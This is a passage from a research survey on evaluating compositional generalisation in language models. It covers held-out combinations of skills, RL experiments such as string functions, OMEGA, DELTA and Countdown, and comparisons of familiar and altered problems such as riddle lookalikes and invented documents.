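The benchmark, which assumes that errors at each step are independent, becomes less useful as the chain gets longer. If a model gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, the benchmark is 35%, but the true figure could be anything from 0% to 90%, depending on how the errors are related. He and colleagues point out that one early error can corrupt every later step, so a long composed task requires sustained accuracy, which a test of single steps doesn't measure.

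### Controls

To find out whether the model's difficulty comes from combining the steps, the evaluator can pose them as separate prompts. Shin and colleagues used a program that gives the model one function and a string, then passes the model's answer back to it with the next function. The program never applies a function itself or corrects a mistake. If the model scores 70% this way but 30% when it gets the whole problem at once, it can carry out both steps but has trouble combining them. This control also measures g on the strings the model produces with f, which removes coverage shift.

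A composed task usually takes more steps than a single-skill task, so a model may fail it simply because it is longer. One control is a task that repeats a single skill for the same number of steps. For example, He and colleagues compared tasks that only insert items into a data structure with tasks that mix insertions and deletions. The function f would be a poor choice for this control, because removing repeated neighbours a second time changes nothing.

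Comparing familiar and unfamiliar combinations of the same length is more direct. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, tested models on three-step combinations, some of which had appeared in the models' training and some of which hadn't. Park and colleagues likewise kept the count of numbers in a puzzle fixed when they tested withheld patterns, and tested length separately with larger puzzles.

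Invented names prevent the model from guessing what a function does. Yuan and colleagues gave their functions names such as "func_15" and "func_16". They showed the model the definitions only while it was generating worked solutions for the first stage of training, then removed the definitions from the prompts. A model that hadn't gone through that stage couldn't know what "func_16" meant.

A model may already know a rule even if its name is invented. Removing adjacent duplicates from a string is a common programming exercise, and a model may have seen it combined with other string operations during pretraining. Evaluators can invent the rules too, for example with an arbitrary table of letter replacements. But they then have to teach the model those rules from scratch, and it may fail the composed task only because it learned them poorly.

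Some combinations let the model skip a skill. If h doubles every letter, f(h(x)) always equals f(x), so a model that ignores h gets full marks. The same can happen with particular strings. Since "ab" contains no repeats, g(f("ab")) equals g("ab"). Shin and colleagues started with the functions of Yuan and colleagues and dropped those that duplicated another function or left most strings unchanged, leaving 21. They kept a problem only if every function in it changed the final answer. They also placed all reorderings of the same functions on the same side of the split between training and test, so that a model couldn't train on f(g(x)) and then be tested on g(f(x)).

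These checks still don't show whether a result depends on which combination the evaluator withheld. To test this, the evaluator has to withhold several combinations, as an early experiment with this design shows.

### SCAN and CFQ

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands for a neural network to translate into actions. "Jump twice", for example, becomes JUMP JUMP. They trained recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sentence word by word. When they split the commands at random into training and test sets, the best network translated 99.8% of the test commands correctly.

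Lake and Baroni then tested new combinations with networks that had seen "jump" only by itself during training, but had seen other verbs in combinations such as "walk twice" and "run opposite left". The best network correctly translated only 1.2% of the combinations containing "jump". When they repeated the experiment with "turn left" as the isolated command, the best score was 90.3%. They think this is because the action of turning left also appears in the translations of other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had seen it used in context. An evaluator who had withheld combinations of only one of these commands would have reached a very different conclusion depending on which one they chose.

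In SCAN, accuracy on the remaining combinations with "jump" rose to 38.3% when the training data included 8 different ones, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32. An evaluator who leaves even a small fraction of the withheld combinations in the training data may therefore get a misleadingly high score.

In a separate test of length, the networks trained on commands that needed up to 22 actions and were then tested on commands that needed more. The best network scored 20.8%, but this rose to 60.2% when it was given the correct length of each answer, so many of its errors came from ending the answer at the wrong point.

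*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct response to Lake and Baroni, argued that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalisation. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), a follow-up by Loula and colleagues, including Lake and Baroni, criticised the original findings and instead withheld new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right". The networks generalised considerably better, but the researchers still concluded that the networks hadn't learned the rules of composition.

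In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) measured how much all the combinations differ between the training and test sets, instead of choosing a particular combination to hold out. Their dataset, CFQ, contains 239,357 questions such as "Which costume designer of E.T. married Mannequin's cinematographer?", which a model must turn into database queries. A program generates each question from rules and records which ones it used. The paper calls the single rules "atoms" and the ways of combining them "compounds".

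Let p be the share of a given atom or compound in the training set and q its share in the test set. The divergence between the two sets is

D = 1 − Σ p^α q^(1−α),

where the sum runs over all atoms or all compounds. D is 0 if the sets have identical shares and 1 if they have nothing in common. Keysers and colleagues use α = 0.5 for atoms and α = 0.1 for compounds. The lower value gives a lot of weight to whether a compound appears in training at all. Suppose a test consists entirely of one compound. If that compound is absent from training, the divergence is 1. If it makes up just 1% of the training set, the divergence falls to 1 − 0.01^0.1, or about 0.37. With α = 0.5 it would fall only to 0.9.

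An algorithm then divides the questions so that the atoms stay similar (D at most 0.02) while the compounds differ as much as possible (D about 0.7). Keysers and colleagues trained three types of network, which scored over 97% on a random division of the data but averaged 15% to 19% on the algorithm's divisions. Compound divergence explained most of the variation in accuracy across divisions (R² of 0.81 to 0.88, where 1 would be a complete explanation), while differences in length explained little of it (0.11 to 0.22).

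Even so, one division isn't enough. On the first of the three harder divisions, the networks scored 29% to 37%, about twice their average, although its compound divergence was almost the same as the others'. Keysers and colleagues also warn against tuning a model's training settings on questions that resemble the test, because the settings can then leak information about which combinations to expect, so they used a random division for tuning.

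### When the pretraining data are unknown

These SCAN and CFQ networks started with no knowledge of language, so the researchers controlled everything the networks had seen. The networks' low scores are weak evidence about current language models, but the researchers had more control over training data than most evaluators can have today. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) points out that a pretrained model may already have seen the combinations that an evaluator later withholds.

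An evaluator who can't search the pretraining data can claim only that a combination was absent from later training and that the starting model didn't solve it in a stated number of attempts. This makes the baseline more important, and the evaluator should measure it after the model has learned the single functions, for example in a warm-up before RL, but before it trains on combinations. A model tested earlier will score close to zero simply because it doesn't know what the invented names mean.

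### Recombination and new components

A model that solves g(f(x)) has combined two skills the evaluator supplied, without inventing a new one. For this reason, Sun and colleagues built separate tests for combining skills and for changing strategy. Applying one function after another is also a fairly routine way to combine skills. Even a perfect score on such tasks wouldn't show whether the model can find a method that needs an operation it has never learned.

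The evaluator's list of skills may also differ from the model's. Kong and colleagues distinguish functions from "routing", which determines where each function gets its input. In a simple chain, every step uses the previous result. In f₇(f₁₁(x), f₃(x)), the last function needs two earlier results, so the model has to keep one while it works out the other. A model that has practised only chains may know all three functions and still fail, because it lacks a skill that the evaluator didn't list. Kong and colleagues therefore withheld routing patterns as well as functions. He and colleagues make a similar distinction between chains and tasks that branch and merge.

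Park and colleagues note that solving Countdown requires breaking the target down, for example by looking at its factors, so a list of skills that includes only the four arithmetic operations is incomplete. A list can also separate steps that the model has merged. The model in the grammar experiment learned to do several contractions in one step, so what the researchers counted as a combination had become a single operation for the model.

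### Asking for the rule

Even on a withheld combination of functions, a model could reach the correct answer by applying f and then g, by using a shortcut, or from memory. Shin and colleagues had their model write down the result of each function, which lets evaluators check the steps. However, the written steps may not match the computation that produced the answer.

The software around a model can also combine the steps of a solution. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained models to work inside programs that divide a long task into short, familiar pieces and send each piece to a separate model call. The whole system can then solve an unfamiliar task even though each call handles only a familiar piece. An evaluator who allows such tools should report that they tested the whole system.

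Xu and colleagues propose asking the model for the rule instead of the answers. In their experiment, each input is a string of four letters with two possible values per letter, which gives 16 strings. Each string corresponds to a 4 × 4 grid of dots and stars, and each letter determines four of the grid's cells. The model sees all 16 string-grid pairs and has to write a Python program that produces the right grid for each string.

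The score depends on how compact and how accurate the program is. Xu and colleagues reduce the program to a table of rules and count the letters and cells that the table contains. A program that has found the structure needs eight rules, one for each value of each letter. Every rule links one letter to four cells, so the total is 8 × 5 = 40. A program that just lists all 16 cases needs 16 × (4 + 16) = 320. Each wrong grid adds another 20. If L is the total, limited to the range from 40 to 320, the score is

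C = 100 × (320 − L)/280.

A program with a table of size 60 and one wrong grid has L = 80 and scores about 86.

This separates failures that evaluators would confuse or miss if they only counted correct answers. When each letter controlled one row of the grid, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.7 on average. When each letter controlled four random cells, it got almost every grid right but scored only 0.7, because its programs listed nearly every case. GPT-4o wrote compact programs for the row task, with an average table size of 47, but nearly all the grids they produced were wrong, so it scored 0. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

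The proposal avoids the problem of leaked combinations because the evaluator withholds nothing. It therefore tests whether a model can find the structure in a complete set of examples, rather than whether it can combine known skills in a new way. The results also depend on how easily the model spots the layout, because the random grids have rules just as compact as the rows. The model's program describes the data and may differ from the procedure the model follows when it answers directly. An evaluator could check this by having the model answer new strings directly, running its program on the same strings, and comparing the mistakes.

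## What held-out composed tasks have shown

Researchers have used held-out composed tasks mainly to test whether RL can teach a language model to combine skills it already has. Some found almost no such ability in the trained models, while others found an ability that extended to longer combinations and even to other tasks. The experiments clearly differ in what the models practised before the test.

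### Practice on single skills only

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only on problems that used a single string function. They fine-tuned it on about 116,000 of its own correct solutions, then gave it RL on more problems of the same kind. The model scored about 90% on single functions, under 25% on pairs, and close to zero on combinations of three or more.

Sun and colleagues got a similar result in mathematics with OMEGA. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL on the separate skills, then tested it on problems that required more than applying one skill and then the other. In one type, the model must find the number of nested patterns inside a polygon.

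RL often raised accuracy on the single skills above 69%, but accuracy on the combined problems mostly rose by about 6 points or less, and it didn't rise at all on those about common divisors of polynomials. In some cases, the single skills were still too weak to expect much more. For example, accuracy on polygon rotation rose from 13% to about 80%, but accuracy on pattern matching rose only from 6% to 22%. If errors on the two skills were independent, the model would solve only about 18% of problems that need both.

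He et al. compared training on single skills with training on composed tasks, using data structures such as arrays and search trees. A single-skill problem might ask a model to insert the number 4 into the array [1, 2, 3] at a given position. A composed problem asks for the final array after a series of insertions and deletions. They trained one copy of a model on single operations and another on series of operations, for the same number of RL steps. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems went up to 30.

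Training on single operations did little or nothing to improve performance on mixed series for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The gap was widest for segment trees, which a model builds by working out several branches and then merging them. The copy trained on single operations performed them almost perfectly, but its accuracy on whole trees quickly fell to near zero as the trees grew.

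He and colleagues explain this with an upper limit on how often a model fails a composed task:

failure rate ≤ C × ε.

Here ε is the model's error rate on single-skill problems, and C is the largest ratio between how often a situation arises over the whole composed task and how often it arises in single-skill practice. If practice covers the situations in the same proportions as a 20-step task, C is 20, so a model with a 1% error rate could fail up to 20% of tasks. If practice includes one situation only a fifth as often as that, C is 100 and the limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Tasks with branches also make the model choose between several operations that are ready at once, which single-skill practice never requires. A high score on single skills is therefore weak evidence about the composed task, although a model may fail less often than the limit allows.

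Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found a case in which practice on single skills was enough. In the BouncingSim part of their programming benchmark, DELTA, a model has to write a program that calculates where a ball bouncing inside a polygon will be at a given time. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with RL on 6,000 problems, each with one complication, such as gravity or a moving container. They rewarded a program only if it passed every test.

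After 300 RL steps, the model solved 70–85% of new problems with one complication and 60–70% of problems with two complications it had never practised together, such as a moving container with gravity. If errors on each complication were independent, it would have solved 49–72% of the combined problems, so combining them added little or no difficulty. The starting model had solved almost none of the combined problems, but it rarely solved those with one complication either, so its failures are little evidence of whether it could combine skills.

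The model did less well when a single complication became harder, such as when a smaller container made collisions more frequent. It solved 50–75% of the problems one level above its training, 15–50% at the next level, and under 10% at the hardest. In OMEGA, a model sometimes did better on harder versions of a problem than on problems that combined skills. RL on simple logic puzzles raised accuracy by 61 points on puzzles of the same difficulty and by 53 points on harder ones. But accuracy on the hardest common-divisor problems stayed at 3%. An evaluator therefore can't infer from success on harder problems that a model can combine skills, or the reverse.

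### Practice on some combinations

In a second version of their experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained the model with RL on pairs of functions and rewarded it only for the correct final string. It then solved 64% of pairs made from the group of functions it had never practised combining. It also solved 27% of combinations of three functions, although it had never practised more than two. On combinations of four, accuracy rose from 1% to about 15%.

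These gains are large, but accuracy is still far below what the single skills predict. At 90% per function, a model with independent errors should solve 81% of pairs, 73% of combinations of three and 66% of combinations of four. Some of the shortfall may come from harder intermediate strings rather than from trouble with combining. Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the model's responses to three-function problems by type of error. Before practice on pairs, more than half of the responses ignored the combination, often by applying one function and stopping, and over a third misread how the functions fitted together. After RL on pairs, no responses ignored the combination, and most failures were errors in applying a single function.

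Imitation didn't have this effect. When Yuan and colleagues used rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs, the model solved only 15% of the withheld pairs and never more than 2.6% of combinations of three. One possible reason is that imitation also copies the mistakes in successful attempts, as it did in the rewrite-grammar study. But copied mistakes can't be the whole explanation. When He and colleagues fine-tuned a model on error-free worked solutions written by a program, it did well on problems of the lengths it had practised, but much worse than the RL-trained model on longer ones.

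With more attempts per problem, the starting model caught up with the RL-trained model on combinations of two functions, as in the experiments of Yue and colleagues. On combinations of five, the RL-trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues conclude that RL taught a new skill, and that earlier studies missed such gains because they used problems the starting model could already solve.

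Part of the gain may have come from RL restoring an ability that Llama already had. Before RL, the model had trained on 116,000 solutions that each applied exactly one function, which may have taught it to apply one function and stop. Researchers could check this by giving the original Llama the function definitions and testing it on the same combinations.

The ability also carried over to Countdown puzzles. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the basic skills of Countdown, then gave it RL on string functions only. Accuracy on three-number puzzles was about 17% with no RL, 20% after RL on single functions and 35% after RL on single functions and pairs. A model that had practised pairs of string functions but had not learned the basic Countdown skills failed completely. Yuan and colleagues see these results as evidence of a general ability to combine skills. Practice on pairs might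 also have taught the model to work longer on a problem, which would help in a puzzle that rewards trying several options.

Park and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models RL directly on Countdown puzzles with three and four numbers. When they withheld A/B + C and its four-number extensions from training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use these patterns on puzzles of the same length, though it had almost never done so before RL. It mastered the three-number pattern first, and began to produce each pattern before it could apply it reliably. The step from the practised patterns was small, because only this one family was missing and the model still practised close relatives such as A/B − C and A × B + C.

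Combinations with the same number of operations also differed in difficulty. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on all the patterns, its four-number solutions were correct 88% of the time if they divided one pair of numbers by another. The figure was 77% if they divided a three-number expression by a single number, but 61% if they divided a single number by a three-number expression, as in A/(B − C/D). Park and colleagues think this last form is difficult because the model has to write the division sign before it has worked out the expression that follows. The differences were smaller in the 7-billion-parameter model, where the figures were 91%, 83% and 80%.

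He and colleagues found that practice on series of operations improved performance on series and largely preserved or improved performance on single operations. One reason is that every series begins with a single operation. If a mistake there always ruins the final answer, a model that completes 90% of series correctly must get the first operation right at least 90% of the time. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because each series contains several operations, so the model trained on series got more practice in the same number of RL steps. The same pattern appeared in a pilot experiment in which models turned requests into calls to software functions. Practice on requests that needed several calls also prepared the model for single calls, but not the other way round.

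But practice on combinations doesn't always help. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) used arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, in which results wrap round after 10, so 7 + 5 = 1. Each problem gave the numbers random new names. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on short problems, then gave it RL on chains of three to five problems in which each answer feeds into the next problem. RL substantially improved performance on chains if the fine-tuning data had included chains of two. Without those chains of two, RL brought no improvement, even though the model had learned to solve the separate problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that RL can extend composition but doesn't teach it from scratch, and they note that this is in tension with the string-function results.

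### Puzzles the starting model never solved

The other main part of DELTA uses Manufactoria, a computer game from 2010 in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues turned it into a programming task with their own notation. A "puller" removes the first colour on the tape and routes the robot according to that colour. A "painter" adds a colour to the end. In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

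Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 failed all 12,800 attempts at these puzzles, 128 for each of the 100 test puzzles, so its average success rate was probably below about 0.02%. Sun and colleagues then trained it on 742 other HAS puzzles with three reward schemes.

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Only for a program that passes every test | No progress |
| For the share of tests passed | Early progress that levelled off after about 100 steps, with complete solutions below 0.01% |
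| For the share of tests passed at first, then only for complete solutions | Complete solutions stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly until the model solved the whole family |

The first scheme failed because no attempt earned a reward. Partial credit helped the model get close enough to occasionally produce a complete solution. The stricter reward could then make complete solutions more common. Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise "grokking", a term for generalisation that appears abruptly after long training.

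Practice on easier puzzles could replace the partial credit, but only if the puzzles were the right kind. The model learned HAS after practising on puzzles about recognising colour patterns, but not after practising on equally difficult puzzles that treated the colours as digits and compared numbers. Even with partial credit, the model never produced a complete solution on a harder family called PREPEND.

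### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate the cause of any disagreement.

| Experiment | Combinations practised | How the skills fit together | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| String functions | None | One function after another | Under 25% on pairs |
| String functions | Pairs of other functions | One function after another | 64% on pairs |
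| OMEGA | None | Two methods within one mathematical argument | Mostly gains of 6 points or less |
| BouncingSim | None | Parts of one program | 60–70% on pairs |
| Countdown | Other patterns | Nested arithmetic operations | Learned the withheld patterns |
| Renamed numbers | Chains of 3–5 in RL, with or without chains of 2 beforehand | One answer feeds into the next problem | Improved only with chains of 2 beforehand |

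Yuan and colleagues suggest that OMEGA's models failed because nothing in their training rewarded combining skills. The string-function experiments are good evidence for this, because the same model succeeded only when its RL included pairs of functions. The data-structure experiments also support it. But this can't be the only cause, since the BouncingSim model had no practice with the combinations either.

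In DELTA, Sun and colleagues attribute the exception to a difference in what "composition" means in each case. A programmer can often add gravity to a simulation with a moving container by putting two pieces of code together. To find the common divisor of two polynomials, a solver has to see how a method for whole numbers relates to a method for roots, not just carry out one after the other. A good score on the first kind of task therefore doesn't predict a good score on the second. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also used different models, and in OMEGA the single skills were sometimes weak.

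A third possible cause is that the starting model had already been trained on the combinations. Sun and colleagues describe bouncing-ball programs as a widely used informal test of language models, so Qwen3's training data may well have included examples with several complications. By contrast, nobody had written programs in their Manufactoria notation before. The starting model's earlier RL training may also have included combinations. *Composition-RL* (He and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make harder RL problems by joining existing ones. If a developer has used such a method, an evaluator who assumes the released model has not seen combinations will overestimate the effect of later training.

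The evidence that earlier exposure matters comes mainly from the experiment with renamed numbers and the rewrite-grammar study, because researchers varied the exposure in both. Exposure alone doesn't seem to be enough, since Qwen2.5 made no progress without the chains of two, even though its pretraining data must have included many multi-step word problems.

Rewards for lucky guesses may explain that failure better than a complete inability to learn composition. With only 11 possible answers, a model that guesses is right 9% of the time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues sampled eight attempts per problem, so a guessing model would get at least one right 53% of the time. If the model couldn't yet solve chains of three to five, most of its rewards would have gone to lucky guesses. In the string-function experiment, the model was unlikely to guess the right string and already solved some pairs before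 RL, so its rewards were a much better guide to which attempts had combined the functions correctly. Krishnamurthy and colleagues could test this explanation by starting RL on chains of two, without showing the model any such chains beforehand.

Manufactoria provides the strongest evidence that rewards matter, because the reward scheme changed while the model and puzzles stayed the same. Someone who had tried only the first scheme could have concluded that RL can't teach a 4-billion-parameter model to solve HAS puzzles. But reward can't explain the weak results in OMEGA, because the training didn't include the combined problems.

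The evidence on similarity between skills is harder to interpret. In OMEGA's two most successful cases, RL on the single skills raised accuracy on the combined problems by 7.5 and 15 points. When Sun and colleagues replaced one of the practised skills with a related one, the gain shrank, and when they replaced both, it often disappeared or became a loss. They conclude that RL helps with combinations only if the skills are conceptually aligned. But if the test problem stayed the same, the replacement also removed practice in a skill the problem required, which would reduce the gain regardless of how similar the skills were. The two kinds of practice before HAS are a cleaner comparison because the puzzles were about equally difficult. However, they show that related practice helps a model learn a new family, not that similar skills are easier to combine.

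Informative rewards and practice in combining skills are the best-supported causes of success on held-out composed tasks. Exposure during pretraining probably matters too, but nobody could measure it in most of these experiments.

### Composition supplied by the prompt or the software

A combination can also appear for the first time in a model's prompt. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* points out that training can't cover every combination, because the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 25 functions, there are 25⁴, or 390,625, possible four-step chains. Ideally, a model would learn each skill from simple examples and need only a few composed examples to learn how to combine them.

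The paper found that models must recognise a composed task and match the skills to its steps. This fits the string-function results, where the model often failed at both before it practised pairs. The theoretical part is about whether any learning rule could achieve low error from such examples. If one could, the task would be possible, but existing models might still not have learned such a rule.

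A composed example in the prompt counts as exposure, so success is better evidence of recombination if the prompt demonstrates f and g only separately and clearly defines the order in which to apply them.

The software around a model can supply even more. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct with RL inside several such systems. In the most successful one, a main model writes code that divides the text and combines the answers, so it never has to read the whole text. In the OOLONG task, for example, fresh copies of the model label many short entries and the code adds up the labels.

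The systems were trained on short tasks and tested on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. In OOLONG, the text grew from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. The system that could call other copies of itself generalised best. The model without added software often did better on the short training tasks but improved less on the long ones. A version that could run code but not call other copies also did well when a short program could solve the task, but it struggled when the task required judging the meaning of many separate entries.

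Training the system to classify questions also improved its performance on a similar task with spam messages. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to each call being "locally in-distribution", by which they mean that the model can reliably solve its piece, whether or not it trained on such problems. This makes the explanation partly circular, although on OOLONG they confirmed that the copies of the model labelled entries about as accurately in the test as in training.

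Zhang and colleagues also compared the main model's actions in training and testing. Its actions on long tasks closely resembled those that had succeeded on short ones, as one would expect if the main model had learned one way of dividing a task and reused it, with the software doing the repetition. The whole system solved tasks that the model alone couldn't, but this is evidence of a familiar method applied on a larger scale. To credit the main model with a new combination, an evaluator would need to show that it divided the task in a way it hadn't practised and that the software didn't prescribe.

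### Combining methods and changing strategy

Yuan and colleagues define new skills as strategies that solve previously unsolvable problems by combining existing abilities. Reliable recombination meets that definition, but it doesn't show that a model can give up a method that no longer works and find a different one, which is what the transformative tests in OMEGA and DELTA were meant to measure.

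In one OMEGA test, the model practises finding the roots of polynomials by listing possible fractions and trying each one. It then has to solve x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, which has no fraction as a root. The substitution x = t − 2/t turns this into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, which is a quadratic in t⁵. Its solutions are t⁵ = 8 and t⁵ = −4, and both give the same real root, ⁵√8 − ⁵√4. The substitution is itself an established technique.

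Sun and colleagues found that accuracy on the transformative problems was near zero in most settings after RL. The only notable improvement was 10 points, and the model's written work showed that it had still used the old method, on variants easy enough for that method to work. On matrix rank problems, RL raised accuracy on the practised type by 56 points but lowered it on the new type by 30 points, from 70% to 40%.

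BouncingSim's transformative problems included balls that move in perfectly repeating paths, such as straight up and down. The trained model solved almost none of them. Sun and colleagues say these problems require new insights about the motion, but an accurate general simulator should also reproduce a repeating path. The programs may have failed because of small numerical errors or unusual collisions, so this result is less convincing than the polynomial test.

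Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment with their renamed numbers. Some problems give a starting number and ask for the result of a series of operations, while others give the result and ask for the starting number. A model can work forwards or backwards on either type, but forwards is easier when the starting number is given and backwards is easier when the result is given. They fine-tuned separate copies of the model on forward solutions, backward solutions or a mixture, then trained all the copies with RL on longer problems of both types. The table shows percentage accuracy on the longer problems before and after RL.

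| Solutions shown before RL | Find the result | Find the starting number |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1 → 99.3 | 10.7 → 11.0 |
| Backward only | 11.9 → 11.6 | 38.9 → 96.0 |
| Both | 64.3 → 97.1 | 27.1 → 94.1 |

When the model had both strategies available, it quickly learned through RL which one to use for each type of problem. When it had only one, its accuracy on the type that strategy suited less stayed close to the 9% expected from guessing. The model didn't discover the missing strategy through RL, even though the strategy was simple and the model had practised all the arithmetic it required. One reason may be that the training method penalised the model for moving far from its fine-tuned behaviour.

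These tests used models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and fairly short RL runs, so they don't show what much larger models can do. The BouncingSim model solved most of its combined problems and almost none of its transformative ones, so a model can score high on withheld combinations with almost no ability to change strategy.

Manufactoria comes closest to a counterexample. RL led the model to a procedure that solved every HAS puzzle, in a notation that didn't exist when it was pretrained. The starting model had shown no sign of this procedure in thousands of attempts, but the underlying method was probably in the training data. A chain of pullers that tracks how much of a sequence has appeared is a finite-state machine, which computer science textbooks use for this purpose, so the model may have translated a familiar method into an unfamiliar notation. The partial rewards also guided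 it there by giving credit to incomplete factories that were nearly right. An evaluator could distinguish translation from invention more clearly by asking the starting model to solve the same puzzles in Python. If it succeeds, it already had the method and lacked only a way to express it in the new notation.

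## Comparing familiar problems with altered ones

Evaluators use a paired design to estimate how much a model relies on recall. They take a problem the model has probably seen and write a second version that needs the same reasoning but has a solution the model is unlikely to have memorised. For example, posing the same puzzle in Python and in the notation of the game Manufactoria keeps the method fixed and changes only how familiar the problem looks. A large fall in accuracy from the first version to the second suggests that recall helped with the first.

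### What evaluators change

Evaluators can alter a problem in three main ways, which test for different kinds of memory.

| Alteration | With the sum of the odd numbers below 1,000 | What a fall suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers or names | Use the odd numbers below 1,400 (490,000) | The model recalled the answer or relied on familiar details |
| New rules | Subtract every second odd number instead of adding it (−500) | The model's procedure works only under the usual rules |
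| Familiar form, different solution | Add only the odd numbers that are divisible by 4 (0) | The model responded to the form without checking the content |

A model can solve an altered problem with a memorised method, so comparing familiar problems with altered ones is better for detecting recalled answers and rigid procedures than for identifying new methods.

In an early example from 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave models familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules, such as addition in base 9. The models did considerably worse than under the usual rules. GSM1K, from 2024, is a set of new school mathematics problems written to match the older GSM8K in style and difficulty. GSM-Symbolic turned GSM8K problems into templates, so that researchers could change the names and numbers and keep the structure.

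### New names and numbers in familiar documents

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) applied the template method to longer texts. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten invented versions of each introduction by replacing its names, numbers and dates, using rules to keep the new versions coherent. For example, if a text reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the replacement numbers also have to add up.

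The model always receives the document and an instruction to use nothing else, so it needs no outside knowledge to answer. Even so, all nine models did significantly worse on the invented documents when a question required reasoning and its answer changed with the replacements, losing between 6.5 and 8.1 percentage points. Across all questions, the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. This small fall means it made nearly 1.8 times as many errors.

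Tighidet and colleagues found little evidence for the simplest explanation, that models ignore the document and recite what they know about the real topic. If models did this, their wrong answers about an invented document should often be the right answers about the real one, but this was true of only 1.0% to 3.2% of failures on the reasoning questions. The invented names might have removed the cue that triggers recall, so the researchers also tested four models on documents that kept the real names and changed only numbers and dates. The rate was still about 2% to 3%.

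Familiarity may help in less direct ways. Familiarity with the Apollo programme, for example, may help a model keep track of who did what or detect when its answer looks wrong. Invented names may also be harder to process. If that difficulty were the whole explanation, accuracy should also fall on questions whose answers stay the same after the replacements, but only three of the nine models did significantly worse on those. This comparison is imperfect, because the two groups contain different questions, and a model that recalls the real answer would still be right when the answer hasn't changed.

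Tighidet and colleagues also checked whether the fall was larger for documents whose names appeared more often in OLMo 3's training data, and found no clear relationship (a correlation of −0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero). More reasoning didn't remove the gap between real and invented documents, which for GPT-OSS-20B was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 points at both medium and high effort. The experiment shows that familiar content helps, but it doesn't identify the mechanism.

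If an evaluator leaves some real names in a document, the altered details can contradict what the model learned about those people in training. The evaluator may then be measuring the effect of that contradiction as well as the loss of familiarity. When Tighidet and colleagues varied the share of names and numbers they replaced, six of seven models were least accurate at 50% to 80% and recovered slightly when everything was replaced. The recoveries were under one point and may be due to chance.

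### Riddles without the trick

Invented documents remove the help of memory, and lookalike riddles go further by making the remembered answer wrong. In one of the 30 pairs in *The Riddle Riddle*, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The usual answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the lookalike, he rides out on Monday, and the answer is simply that Monday comes after Sunday.

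The researchers gave all 60 items to nine models, ten times each, and another model graded the answers. They also tested 100 adults, who each answered three real riddles and three lookalikes. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the models.

| | Real riddles | Lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
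| Average of all nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |

Looking for a trick that was no longer there caused 90.8% of the models' errors on riddle lookalikes. People's most common error on real riddles was the opposite, taking the question literally.

To measure recall, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of each real riddle and had it complete the rest. A model that reproduced a riddle more closely was more likely to solve that riddle and less likely to solve its lookalike. Each standard deviation increase in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 on the real riddle and by 0.76 on the lookalike. For a model that would otherwise solve the riddle 85% of the time and the lookalike 51% of the time, that corresponds to about 89% and 44%. A general difference in difficulty between riddles and lookalikes wouldn't produce this pattern, so it is the best evidence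 in the experiment that memory affected the answers.

But a model that has memorised a riddle's solution won't necessarily misapply it to a lookalike. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, yet Claude lost 63 points on the lookalikes and Gemini lost only 10. Gemini seems to have detected the change in wording.

Some of the lookalikes are also strange questions. One asks what has keys and can open locks, and the accepted answers are a locksmith, anyone else with keys, or a keychain. A model that answers "a piano" may have assumed that the user misquoted a famous riddle, which is sometimes a sensible assumption in ordinary conversation. The researchers accepted alternative answers that made logical sense, and the main result was the same under stricter scoring.

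The experiment tested every model without extended reasoning, so it doesn't show whether a model that checks the question at length would make the same mistakes. This matters because extra reasoning made a large difference in chess.

### Chess positions that players don't reach

Pleiss and colleagues compared three sets of 500 chess positions instead of altering individual problems. The rules are the same in all three, but the positions become less familiar from one set to the next.

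- The common positions occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games.
- To make near-common positions, they played ten random legal moves for each side from the start of a game and discarded any position that was in the database.
- For the artificial positions, they put the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, keeping only valid positions that were absent from the database.

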